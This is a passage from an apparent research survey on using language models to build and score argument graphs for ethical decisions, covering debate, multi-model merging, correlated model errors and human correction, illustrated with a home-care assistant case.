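Models may argue better for the side they favour because that side is better. Many of Carro and colleagues' scenarios fit this explanation. In one, a student decides whether to look up answers during an online exam, and in another, a shopper decides whether to mock a stranger's height to amuse friends. Any competent writer would make a stronger case for the decent answer, and a pipeline that forced the two cases to be equally strong would discard information about which side is better. On this view, a stance that developers have trained into a model with a lot of human feedback is often a fair guide to the merits.

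That is probably right for easy cases. But if we could rely on the model's stance in hard cases, we could ask for it directly and skip the arguments. A designer builds an argument graph to check that stance, and arguments that only reflect the stance can't check it, even when it is correct.

An experiment can separate the two explanations if it uses models that disagree. Suppose model A favours telling the daughter and model B favours silence. Each writes the best case it can for both options, and people who don't know which model wrote what rate the results. Write the quality of model $m$'s case for side $s$ as

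$$q_{m,s} = a_m + b_s + c \cdot [\,s \text{ is } m\text{'s prior stance}\,],$$

where $a_m$ is the model's general skill, $b_s$ is how strong a case the side allows, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The slant is $c$. For each model, subtract the rating of its case for silence from the rating of its case for telling. The model's skill cancels, leaving $b_{\text{tell}} - b_{\text{silent}} + c$ for A and $b_{\text{tell}} - b_{\text{silent}} - c$ for B. Half the difference between these two results is the slant, and their average is the difference in merit.

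If model A, which favours telling, scored 0.72 for its telling case and 0.58 for its silence case, and model B, which favours silence, scored 0.68 and 0.62, the gaps would be 0.14 and 0.06. The average gap, 0.10, would be the difference in merit between the two sides, and the slant would be 0.04, the amount by which each model's gap differs from that average. Both models would have made a better case for telling, even though B favoured silence, and most of A's gap would come from the greater merit of telling rather than from A's bias.

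The formula assumes that the two models have no other difference that favours one side, such as B being unusually good at writing about privacy. Using several models with each stance would help, as would training one model to hold each stance in turn. The raters need to come from both sides of the question, or the ratings will reflect their views instead of Haiku's. The same approach works for scoring if the arguments stay fixed and only the scorer's stance changes, which is close to what Garg did with characters and stories.

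Some of the data for a first attempt may already exist. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy sessions, all four models argued for both answers to every question before the same judge, and the researchers have published their data. Where two models had opposite stances on a question, comparing them would cancel out the judge's own preference, which affects both equally. It is unclear whether the 145 questions include enough of these cases, because the models seem to have agreed on most of them.

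## Does making the model argue both sides correct the bias?

Until someone runs that experiment, a designer can't know how much a model slants its arguments, but can still decide which side it argues. *Adversarial generation* means having opposed roles write the arguments, or telling a critic to attack existing ones. The designer can set a quota for each side, stage a debate, or give a critic a list of standard questions.

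### Quotas, debates and critical questions

Freedman and colleagues' ArgLLM has a quota of one argument for and one against the claim. In one version, the same quota also applies to each of those two arguments. The researchers prompt the model for one short argument at a time and tell it to return "N/A" if it finds no valid and convincing one.

With a one-layer quota, the model would probably give only the danger of missed doses and the request for confidentiality as arguments about the claim "tell her". A second layer requires an attack on "missed doses endanger him", and the doctor's instruction belongs there. But the model could meet the quota with "a few missed doses rarely do much harm", without using the patient's record.

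In a debate with assigned sides, the debaters may be two different models or two copies of the same model. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had the debaters argue simultaneously in each of three rounds before a judge chose an answer. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. A tool marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story.

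In the same set-up, a debater assigned to argue for "keep quiet" could search the medical record for a reply to "missed doses endanger him" and quote the doctor's note. It could also use all three rounds to argue for the patient's right to privacy, since the rules don't require it to answer any particular point.

A critic can instead ask the critical questions for each argument scheme. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, take these questions from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and his co-authors. If an argument cites an expert, for example, the critic asks whether that person is an expert in the relevant field. If it recommends an action as a means to a goal, the critic asks what other goals the action conflicts with, what the alternatives are and what other consequences the action might have.

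A critic who asks the questions about goals and alternatives of "tell her, to protect his health" would bring up the request for confidentiality and the option of asking the patient first, but not the doctor. But "missed doses endanger him" is an argument from cause to effect, so the critic asks whether other factors in this case interfere with the effect. To answer, the critic has to look for something unusual about this patient.

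Critical questions therefore seem the most likely of these methods to bring out "his doctor told him to stop", provided the critic recognises the type of argument and can read the record. If the record gives no reason, "we don't know why he stopped" still answers the question, but a quota leaves no room for that answer. This ranking is a judgement based on how the methods work, and no one appears to have compared them on such a case.

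Models may also write poor questions. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri had two models write questions about passages from political debates, many of the questions were irrelevant or did not challenge the argument. Most of the models' questions were requests for evidence, while most questions from Walton's templates tested the links between premises, so a critic should probably use both.

### Why opposition might help

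Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 because a person who could not find the flaw in an argument alone might still recognise it once an opponent had pointed it out. The same reasoning applies to a model that gives one-sided arguments. If the model tends to omit objections to telling the daughter, a copy assigned only to argue for silence can't omit them as easily, and each side's arguments are open to rebuttal by the other.

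Khan and colleagues' results support this. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48 to 76 percent and that of human judges from 60 to 88 percent. With a single adviser, a setup called consultancy, model judges were 54 percent accurate and human judges 78 percent. The researchers also made the arguments more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. Judges of debates then became more accurate, while model judges who heard a single adviser became less accurate. More persuasive arguments seem to help the judge when there is an opponent and mislead the judge when there isn't.

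Most argument pipelines copy only part of this design. Irving and his co-authors wanted to train debaters to win, so that they would be rewarded for finding flaws in an opponent's argument. Khan and colleagues imitated that incentive by selecting the most persuasive version. ArgLLM uses the argument the model writes when asked. Prompting the model to attack a claim assigns it a role but doesn't make it search for the best attack.

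More recent studies also found that debate helps people. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge 121 factual claims about it. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while a single adviser left it at about 60 percent. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6 percent of debates. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments on unfamiliar technologies, about half the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, and a single adviser didn't help.

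The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. In an ArgLLM pipeline, a model assesses the arguments, so the evidence is stronger for showing a debate to the patient's doctor than for feeding one into a formula.

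Debate also seems to work best when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In their review of earlier experiments, Carro and colleagues report that without such an advantage, debate does not consistently beat a judge who answers alone. For the home-care assistant, access to the medical record may matter more than the number of debate rounds.

### Questions without an agreed answer

All these studies measured success by comparing the judge's choice with a known answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used questions that have no known answer, so it can't show whether debate produces better moral verdicts. No other study seems to have shown this either.

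Researchers can measure whether verdicts on such questions depend on things that shouldn't matter. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, chosen because they divided commenters most. The models weren't assigned sides. They gave a verdict on who was to blame, read one another's reasons and could change their verdicts over up to four rounds.

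When two models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in at most 3.1 percent of the dilemmas, while the other models revised theirs in 28 to 41 percent. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 strongly tended to adopt verdicts already given. A designer who had tried only one format would therefore have learned little about GPT-4.1's moral views.

When models began a discussion in disagreement and ended in consensus, the values they appealed to also became 30 to 60 percent more similar. Convergence may be reasonable when the aim is a joint verdict, but an argument graph should include the objections that people or models drop as they reach agreement. Assigning sides helps to preserve these objections, as does collecting each side's opening arguments before it reads the other's. Collecting them this way also avoids the second speaker's advantage described earlier.

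A model assigned one side of a debate may not argue for it. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) describes a case from a debating competition in which a system argued the user's side instead of its own. Human annotators failed the reply on all four criteria for that reason, while six frontier models acting as judges passed it on all four. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to rely entirely on models to check whether a system argues its assigned side.

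### Two copies of one model

If both debaters are copies of the same model, neither can use a fact or idea that the model lacks. Assigning them opposite sides can still help by leading each to draw on different material, but both will tend to omit the same things.

Suppose a copy has a 90 percent chance of thinking of the decisive point in half of all cases, and a 10 percent chance in the other half. On average, it finds the point half the time. Two writers who each found it half the time, with unrelated gaps, would together find it in 75 percent of cases. Two copies find it in only

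$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.1^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.9^2) = 0.59,$$

or 59 percent. Ten copies find it in about 83 percent of cases, compared with 99.9 percent for ten writers with unrelated gaps. Assigning opposite roles may raise the 10 percent, and how much it does so is what a test of adversarial generation should measure. The finding that a single model covered only about half of people's main arguments, even when told to vary its own as widely as possible, suggests that some gaps persist.

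Discussion among copies of a model doesn't reliably lead them to the truth either. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges and used prompts to give some a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. The judges read a debate and then discussed it. Minority judges with the true belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8 percent of the time, while minority judges with the false belief adopted it only 17.7 percent of the time. The judges were evaluating arguments rather than writing them, but the same pressure could affect copies that revise their arguments together.

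### Objections to calling an ambulance

Giving both sides the same number of arguments doesn't make them equally strong, and sometimes one side should be stronger. Requiring equal numbers prevents a slanted model from favoring one side by listing more arguments for it, but the verdict still depends on how the model scores each argument.

A larger quota causes a different problem when one side has no good case. Suppose the patient collapses and doesn't respond, and the assistant has to decide whether to call an ambulance. The model scores the reason for calling, that he could die, at 0.8. The quota also requires three objections, so the model writes that he dislikes strangers in his home, that a hospital stay would distress him and that someone else may need the ambulance. It scores each objection at 0.5.

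The combined attack is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, which exceeds the support of 0.8. The claim ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.075 ≈ 0.46, and the assistant doesn't call. Without the objections, the claim would have ended at 0.9.

The quota also requires three reasons for calling, and the model could state the danger to his life in three ways. If DF-QuAD counted all three at 0.8, the support would be 0.992 and the assistant would correctly call, but only because one reason was counted three times. The correction for similar arguments would bring the result back to 0.46. A clear-cut case may rest on a single reason, yet it is easy to produce several different bad objections to it.

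A second layer helps because each objection then gets an attacker. If each attacker has a strength of 0.8, the objections fall to 0.1 each and their combined attack is only 0.27. But the quota also requires a supporter for every objection. If each supporter has a strength of 0.5, the objections fall only to 0.35 and their combined attack is 0.73. If the argument about the danger to his life gets a supporter of 0.8 and an attacker of 0.5, it rises to 0.86. The claim ends at about 0.57, so the assistant calls, but the margin is narrow for such an easy decision.

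Under the grounded semantics, the objection "he dislikes strangers in his home" could block the decision by itself, as the request for confidentiality did until someone ranked the values. No score would show that the objection is absurd.

### Do weak objections get low scores?

One could reply that 0.5 is far too high a score for those objections. At 0.2 each, their combined attack would be 0.488, the claim would end at about 0.66 and the assistant would call. If the danger scores 0.8, the assistant would call as long as each of the three objections scores below about 0.41, and a competent scorer should rate objections to calling an ambulance that low.

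ArgLLM's scoring prompt encourages the model to give moderate scores when it isn't completely sure, which can raise the scores of weak objections and lower the score of a decisive reason. The model can also make much larger scoring errors. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, it gave 0.9 to an attack based on a fallacy, and the system rejected a true claim. Lowering that score to 0.5 corrected the verdict.

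*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of the reply. It contains 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, politics and other fields, and people with expertise rated each critique. One position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore he ought to marry her. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this fails because the premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three raters scored the critique's strength at 0, 0 and 0.10, while Claude Opus 4 scored it at 0.9.

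That error was one of the model's worst, so it isn't typical. Across the dataset, Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order. They gave more weight to pairs that the main human rater had scored far apart. GPT-5 did best, with an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ordering. Newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company, so current models have probably improved further. Extra reasoning before the answer made little difference. The researchers deliberately included critiques on which good model judges disagreed, which makes the test harder than ordinary scoring.

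For a quota, however, the scores must be accurate as well as correctly ordered. A model could rank the three objections to calling an ambulance perfectly and still score all of them too high. Cooper and colleagues also measured the size of the scoring errors, and GPT-5's averaged about 0.21 across qualities such as correctness and clarity. If a model overrated three objections that should score 0.25 by that much, each would score 0.46 and the assistant wouldn't call. All three errors would have to be in the same direction, which is plausible if the prompt pushes scores towards the middle.

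More elaborate scoring methods don't seem to solve this. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared asking the model for a score with three methods based on how much its repeated answers differ. Asking for a score was the best method, or statistically tied with the best, in all 36 configurations. The tests used small models and factual claims, so they are weak evidence about moral objections.

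Letting the model return "N/A" avoids manufactured objections, but it also restores some of the freedom to leave arguments out that the quota had removed. A model biased towards telling the daughter might return "N/A" instead of an argument for silence, and "tell her" would then end at 0.85. The wording of this option also matters. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the original prompt allowed an attack only if the claim had some chance of being true. A model that rated a claim as certainly false could therefore return "N/A" just when it had a strong attack, so they corrected the wording.

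Some evidence suggests that forcing balance reduces accuracy in easy cases. On discussions about whether to delete Wikipedia articles, Han and colleagues found that a model asked directly was right 97.4 percent of the time, while ArgLLM was right 87.4 percent of the time with one layer of arguments and 83.6 percent with two. But the quota may not be the main cause, because ArgLLM also started every claim at a neutral score of 0.5. When Freedman and colleagues tested GPT-4o on medical claims, accuracy was 85 percent when they asked it directly and 74 percent with a one-layer quota and a neutral start. With the same quota and the model's own estimate as the starting score, accuracy was 83 percent, so most of the loss there came from discarding that estimate.

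Han and colleagues' Qnt-Arg helped most when the initial estimate was close to 0.5. When the initial estimate was at least 80 percent confident in either answer, adding arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33, a difference that could be due to chance. A designer might therefore require opposing arguments only when the model's initial estimate is near 0.5. That would avoid the problem in the ambulance case, but it could fail in the case of the patient who stopped his drug, because a model that leaves out the doctor's instruction may assign high confidence to telling the daughter.

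## Do several different models fill each other's gaps?

Copies of one model share its gaps, so a designer might instead collect arguments from several companies' models and put them all into one graph. If one model leaves out the doctor's instruction, another may include it. This helps only to the extent that the models leave out different things.

### Merging arguments into one graph

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends ArgLLM to several models. Three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, each build a tree of arguments about the same claim without seeing the others' trees. Each model writes up to three arguments about the claim, and then up to three about each argument, and determines how many are for and how many against.

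The designer can merge the trees in two ways. A *simple union* keeps every argument. *Semantic merging* converts each argument into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and combines arguments from different trees if their numbers are close enough. A fourth model, GPT-4o mini, then scores each argument for relevance, factuality and ambiguity, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength.

Ng and colleagues tested the design on 500 claims from each of the three sets that Freedman and colleagues had created.

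| Method | Common misconceptions (%) | Multi-step questions (%) | Medical claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of the three models, asked directly | 72.4 | 64.2 | 57.0 |
| Vote of three separate graphs, neutral start | 68.3 | 66.1 | 56.8 |
| One merged graph, neutral start | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| One merged graph, started from GPT-4o mini's estimate | 83.7 | 80.4 | 73.3 |

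(The last row uses two layers of arguments, and the other graphs use one.)

Merging the graphs was one to three points more accurate than taking a vote across them. Starting from GPT-4o mini's estimate of the claim raised accuracy much more, by about 13 points on average. On medical claims, GPT-4o mini did better alone than with the three weaker models' arguments, so extra sources can hurt when the model scoring the claim is stronger on the subject than the models writing the arguments.

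Semantic merging lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average compared with simple union, even though union counts repeated arguments more than once. One possible reason is that agreement among three models on a factual point is some evidence that it is true, so counting it three times works as a crude vote. That reasoning doesn't apply to the patient's case. All three models would mention the danger of missed doses because it is obvious, and repeating it doesn't make it three times as important.

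Simple union can also let a rebuttal weaken only one copy of an argument. Suppose all three models write "missed doses endanger him" at 0.7, two write the appeal to confidentiality at 0.6, and one includes the doctor's instruction at 0.9. The instruction attacks only the sentence in its own tree, so the other two copies keep their full strength. The combined support is 1 − 0.93 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.916 and the combined attack is 0.84, so the claim ends at 0.54. The assistant tells the daughter even though the graph contains the doctor's instruction, which is the decisive argument. If the designer first merges the copies of each argument, the instruction attacks the only remaining sentence about missed doses and the claim ends at 0.235.

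*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares several possible answers to a question and filters out repetition while the graphs are growing. An orchestrator model chooses three "experts", which in the main tests are all GPT-4o mini with different role prompts. Each expert independently proposes an answer, and each distinct answer becomes the root of its own graph. The experts then give reasons for or against every answer, review one another's reasons and reply to attacks on their own reasons. The orchestrator scores the arguments, and the system normally selects the answer with the greatest strength under DF-QuAD.

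The filter discards a new reason if it is too similar to anything one level up, or to a reason already accepted for the same parent. Jin and colleagues introduced it because near-identical arguments pushed strengths towards 0 or 1. But they combine initial answers only if the wording matches exactly, because merging similar answers had narrowed the later discussion.

The first check could remove rebuttals by mistake, because they tend to share words with the arguments they answer. A program with a crude measure of similarity might discard "his doctor told him to stop the drug" as a restatement of "stopping the drug endangers him".

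ARGORA beat the best of four simpler methods on four of seven question-answering benchmarks, tied on one and did slightly worse on two. The simpler methods queried the same model either once or three times with a vote. The largest gain was on questions about common misconceptions, where accuracy rose from 82.6 to 88.2 percent. The benchmarks used for ARGORA and MArgE do not test moral verdicts.

### How independent are five models?

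If models' omissions were unrelated, a few models would be enough. In the newspaper debates that Kim and colleagues studied, each of the five models covered about 52 percent of the human writers' main arguments when told to vary its own. Each therefore missed 48 percent, and five models with unrelated gaps would together cover

$$1 - 0.48^5 \approx 0.97.$$

Together, the five models covered 73.9 percent, slightly less than the 77 percent that two models with unrelated gaps would have covered. Pooling them still reduced the missing share from 48 to 26 percent.

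Models learn from much of the same text, and their developers tune them in similar ways, so they probably favour the same arguments. But some arguments may be hard for any model to find, and that alone could explain the shortfall. If every model found the same 44 percent of the arguments and had an independent 14 percent chance of finding each of the others, each model would cover about 52 percent, and five together would cover about 74 percent.

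The explanation matters for a designer deciding whether to pay for more models. In that example, ten models would cover about 88 percent of the arguments. But the same figures also fit a case in which every model misses the same 26 percent of the arguments and finds about 70 percent of the rest. In that case, five more models would add almost nothing. The designer could tell the two cases apart by measuring how much two models cover together, which would be about 59 percent in the first case and 67 percent in the second.

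Direct evidence of shared mistakes comes mostly from questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared mistakes more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. A designer who picks the five best models may therefore get less variety than expected, even if they come from different companies.

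Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. MArgE's scorer comes from a different company than its three writers, but it could still give a bad argument a high score if it would make the same mistake as the writer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of $k$ models have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

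$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of models with that correlation could be worth more than 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single model 71.8 percent. If the models had erred independently, the panel would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

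Kohli repeated the test on two other datasets, and the best single model beat the panel on both. The human annotators' errors were less correlated than the models' on all three datasets. Kohli also checked whether the models failed together because some items were hard for everyone. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about an item, explained at most about a third of the shortfall. This supports the idea that models share habits, though an item that people find easy could still be hard for every model.

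The average correlation between pairs of models can hide how often they all fail together. In one test in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all the models were wrong on 3.3 percent of the questions, while the average correlation implied about 0.1 percent. The paper notes that this comparison exaggerates the difference, but a designer who checked models only in pairs would probably still underestimate how often they all miss the same point.

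These results count more against voting than against collecting arguments. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Their majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. A graph can include a consideration that only one model raised, whereas a vote would discard it. The 98.4 percent overstates what a designer could gain, because one of 15 models can easily pick the right option by luck. A person or the scoring model also has to recognise the good argument among the others.

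### Giving one model several perspectives

Assigning different roles to one model costs less than running several models, and it can bring out points the model otherwise misses. Jin and colleagues gave ARGORA a fabricated report of a ransomware attack with planted inconsistencies. Qwen3 14B, a small open model, played three experts who found four of the inconsistencies, including a web address for the attackers that contained the victim's name. The same model working alone found none and judged the report genuine. This is one invented case, but the underlying model was the same, so the additional findings came from the roles and the discussion.

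*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) applied the idea to a moral question with ADEPT, a system that stages debates between ethical personas. In the scenario, 58 patients need ventilators but there are only 32 ventilators. Zohny ran the debate twice, each time with six personas, all played by OpenAI's o3. The personas made opening statements, replied to one another and voted by secret ballot on four policies. Four personas were on both panels: a disability-rights advocate, an intensive-care nurse, a virtue ethicist and a consequentialist. The first panel also had a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist. The second replaced them with a deontologist, who reasons from duties, and a legal arbiter.

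Both panels voted four to two for the same policy, which ranks patients by prognosis and settles ties with a lottery weighted towards people from deprived areas and health workers. It never takes a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. But the policy's supporters and their reasons changed between debates. In the first, supporters argued that such withdrawals come close to intentional killing and damage trust between families and staff, while the nurse and the consequentialist wanted to allow them because this would save more lives. In the second, the legal arbiter argued that English law doesn't support such withdrawals, and both the nurse and the consequentialist switched to the lottery policy. The virtue ethicist switched away from it and joined the deontologist in supporting a stricter rule against withdrawal.

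The two debates would have looked the same from their votes alone. An argument graph built from the first debate would have lacked the legal objection, and one built from the second would have contained much less about care and relationships.

Zohny ran each panel only once, with a setting that makes the model's answers vary, so some votes might have changed in another run with the same personas. The agreement on policy is also weak evidence that the policy is right because, as Zohny points out, o3 may lean towards options that seem fair and uncontroversial, whatever personas it plays. The care ethicist also cited studies inaccurately, and the consequentialist put a value on lost public trust without explaining where the numbers came from.

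The choice of personas creates its own omissions. Zohny warns in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* that if nobody includes, for example, an indigenous health advocate, some injustices may never come up. In the case of the patient who stopped taking his drug, a panel of a utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist could argue about confidentiality without asking about the prescription. A pharmacist persona would be more likely to ask, but the designer would have to think of including one.

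A persona can also change which side the model takes. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave models personas that varied in age, gender, country, class, political ideology and personality, and had them debate 131 dilemmas about relationships. Ideology and personality had the strongest effects on the models' initial stances and on the debates' outcomes. A set of personas that looks varied could therefore still tilt the arguments towards one verdict.

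Different roles don't guarantee different mistakes either. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) had one model play an advocate, a sceptic and a domain expert, each judging whether evidence supported a statement. On one dataset, the advocate's errors had a correlation of 0.927 with the expert's and 0.288 with the sceptic's. By Kohli's formula, the first pair is equivalent to 1.04 independent votes and the second to 1.55. But on another dataset, the advocate's and sceptic's errors had a correlation of 0.983. An opposing role can add something that a second expert doesn't, but a designer would have to test whether it does for their task.

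### When models read one another's answers

Even models with different views can produce similar material if they see one another's answers too early. Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured this by having models debate who was to blame in Reddit dilemmas. When models answered in turn, each earlier speaker in the same round who gave a particular verdict multiplied the odds of GPT-4.1 giving that verdict by 9.2. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise choose a verdict 30 percent of the time, one earlier speaker choosing it would raise that to about 80 percent. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.03, or almost no effect, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The prompt told the models not to change a verdict merely for the sake of consensus.

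The order in which the models answered changed how much they seemed to agree. When Claude and GPT-4.1 answered separately, they gave the same verdict on 66 percent of the dilemmas. When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 could see its answer, they agreed in the first round nearly 90 percent of the time. With GPT-4.1 first, the figure was only about 40 percent. When all three models took turns, they reached consensus on almost every dilemma, but when a panel like this is unanimous, two of the models may just be repeating the third's opinion.

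Not every model conforms, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was somewhat less likely to give a verdict if an earlier speaker had given it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once, and the three main models are now old, so the large differences between models matter more than the figures for any one of them. The study measured verdicts, and nobody appears to have measured how many arguments a model drops after reading another model's. But a model that adopts another's verdict will probably write reasons for it too.

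ARGORA avoids this by collecting each expert's answer before showing it the others'. Jin and colleagues cite research finding that taking turns in human brainstorming can suppress ideas people would have had alone. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work finding that the gains from debate between models come largely from the final vote, not the discussion, so delaying the exchange probably reduces accuracy very little. An argument graph still needs some exchange, because a model can't rebut an argument it hasn't seen. The designer can save each model's first list, then let the other models attack its points but not delete them.

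### Which arguments to keep

After the models have written their lists, the designer has to merge restatements without losing rare points. Keeping only arguments that at least two models produced can lose such points, even though agreement looks like a sign of quality. In the newspaper debate about cleanliness, that rule would have removed at least three of the human writers' points, including the one about cultural differences in hygiene, because only one of the five models found each. It would also have removed the doctor's instruction if only one model had searched the medical record.

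Keeping every point also has a drawback, because some of the points that only one model raises will be filler, and five models will produce more filler than one. Under DF-QuAD, just three irrelevant objections worth 0.1 each were enough to reverse the verdict on telling the daughter.

A designer can keep a rare argument on the list without giving it any weight yet. The system would record which models raised each point, merge restatements, and wait to score any point that only one model raised until somebody has checked whether it is true and relevant. "His doctor told him to stop" would pass this check quickly, because anyone with access to the medical record can look it up. A vague worry about family harmony would need a better reason behind it before being scored.

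## What do people add when they supply or correct the arguments?

A person who looks up the doctor's instruction in the medical record is checking a point that a model has already raised, but people can also supply points that no model has raised. They can write arguments at the start, correct the finished graph, or provide documents from which a model draws its arguments. For example, the patient's doctor could tell the assistant in advance that she stopped the drug, add that fact after seeing the graph, or write it in a record that the assistant reads.

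### Starting from what people said

*EthiX*, by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, collects 686 human-written ethical arguments from Kialo, a website where users build a debate as a tree of supporting and attacking arguments. The arguments cover 22 topics, such as abortion, euthanasia and compulsory vaccination. The researchers labelled each argument with one of eight argument schemes, and to do this they often had to fill in a premise or conclusion that the writer had left out. For example, one user wrote that the death penalty harms both the victims' families and the defendants, but left out the conclusion that states should abolish it. A pipeline that uses people's own words also needs these gaps filled, and a model that fills them could change the argument.

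Data like these could add general reasons that a model seldom gives. They can't include the doctor's instruction, which concerns one patient, so a particular decision needs arguments from people who know the case.

Han and colleagues tested Qnt-Arg, a method that builds a graph of arguments from a specific discussion. For each speaker, a model reads the whole transcript and that person's statements, writes one argument from the speaker's perspective, and labels it as supporting or attacking the claim. In a two-layer graph, the model also writes one supporting and one attacking argument on behalf of each speaker, which can target any argument in the first layer. The speakers provide the perspectives, but the model writes every argument and may add reasons the speakers didn't give.

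The test used 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six collections of debates. The researchers first removed explicit announcements of the results. Both argument methods in this table used two layers.

| Discussions | What the system had to predict | Direct answer (%) | ArgLLM (%) | Qnt-Arg (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change My View (Reddit) | Whether a line of replies changed the poster's view | 68.5 | 61.2 | 70.9 |
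| DebateArt | Whether the "pro" side won | 70.2 | 63.8 | 76.6 |
| CEDAR (Chinese debates) | Whether the affirmative side won | 58.3 | 51.7 | 67.9 |
| IQ2 | Whether the "for" side gained more audience support | 59.1 | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| Supreme Court | Whether the petitioner won | 77.0 | 65.2 | 81.0 |
| Wikipedia deletions | Whether a given outcome was the real one | 97.4 | 83.6 | 97.8 |
| All | | 74.38 | 64.64 | 78.41 |

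Qnt-Arg uses different arguments from ArgLLM. It also scores soundness and relevance separately and takes its starting estimate from another model. When Han and colleagues removed the separate scores and the starting estimate, accuracy was still 72.37 percent, so the speaker-based graph accounts for 7.7 points of the 13.8-point gap between the two methods.

Part of that gain may come from the size of the graph. Counting the claim, a two-layer Qnt-Arg graph has $1 + 3N$ nodes for $N$ speakers, while an ArgLLM graph always has seven. The graphs are the same size with two speakers, but with ten, Qnt-Arg has 31 nodes. ArgLLM could presumably also draw on what the speakers had said, because every input contained the full discussion. The comparison is therefore between one argument per person and one argument per side, rather than between human and machine arguments.

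With ArgLLM's way of scoring, the graph's 72.37 percent accuracy was only slightly better than the 71.82 percent from counting how many speakers were on each side. Asking the model directly was more accurate than either.

Most of these tasks involve judging who won or what somebody decided, not what is right. In one IQ2 debate about whether to accept performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the claim was that the side in favour would gain more support. Qnt-Arg correctly predicted this, giving the claim a final strength of 0.526. Without two of the rebuttals in the graph, the strength would have been 0.492. Those rebuttals questioned whether the opponents' emotional anecdotes would win over undecided voters. They are good arguments about an audience, but they have no bearing on whether athletes should take the drugs.

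### The model's own estimate

Replacing the neutral starting score with a model's estimate raised Qnt-Arg's accuracy from 74.75 to 78.41 percent, but most of the gain depended on which model made the estimate. When the model that scored the arguments also supplied the starting score, accuracy was 75.30 percent, about half a point above the neutral start. The rest of the gain came from using the estimate of Perplexity Decider, a model that outputs scores for a fixed set of answers and was right 76.99 percent of the time without any arguments.

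Han and colleagues could find this out because they knew the outcomes of the debates. A designer of an ethical system has no such outcomes for judging which model's estimate to trust, and using any of the estimates brings back the prior stance that the human arguments were supposed to check.

A starting estimate can also cancel a person's correction. If the claim started at a neutral score, the doctor could keep the assistant silent by raising the score of the patient's request from 0.6 to 0.8. But if a model had started the claim at 0.6, the same correction would leave it at 0.54, and the assistant would tell the daughter anyway.

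### Correcting the graph

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a website that runs ArgLLM and draws the resulting graph of arguments. Users can change an argument's base score with a slider, or click a button to add a supporting or attacking argument, and the site recalculates the verdict. They can also upload PDFs, or type information into a chat and have the model turn it into an argument.

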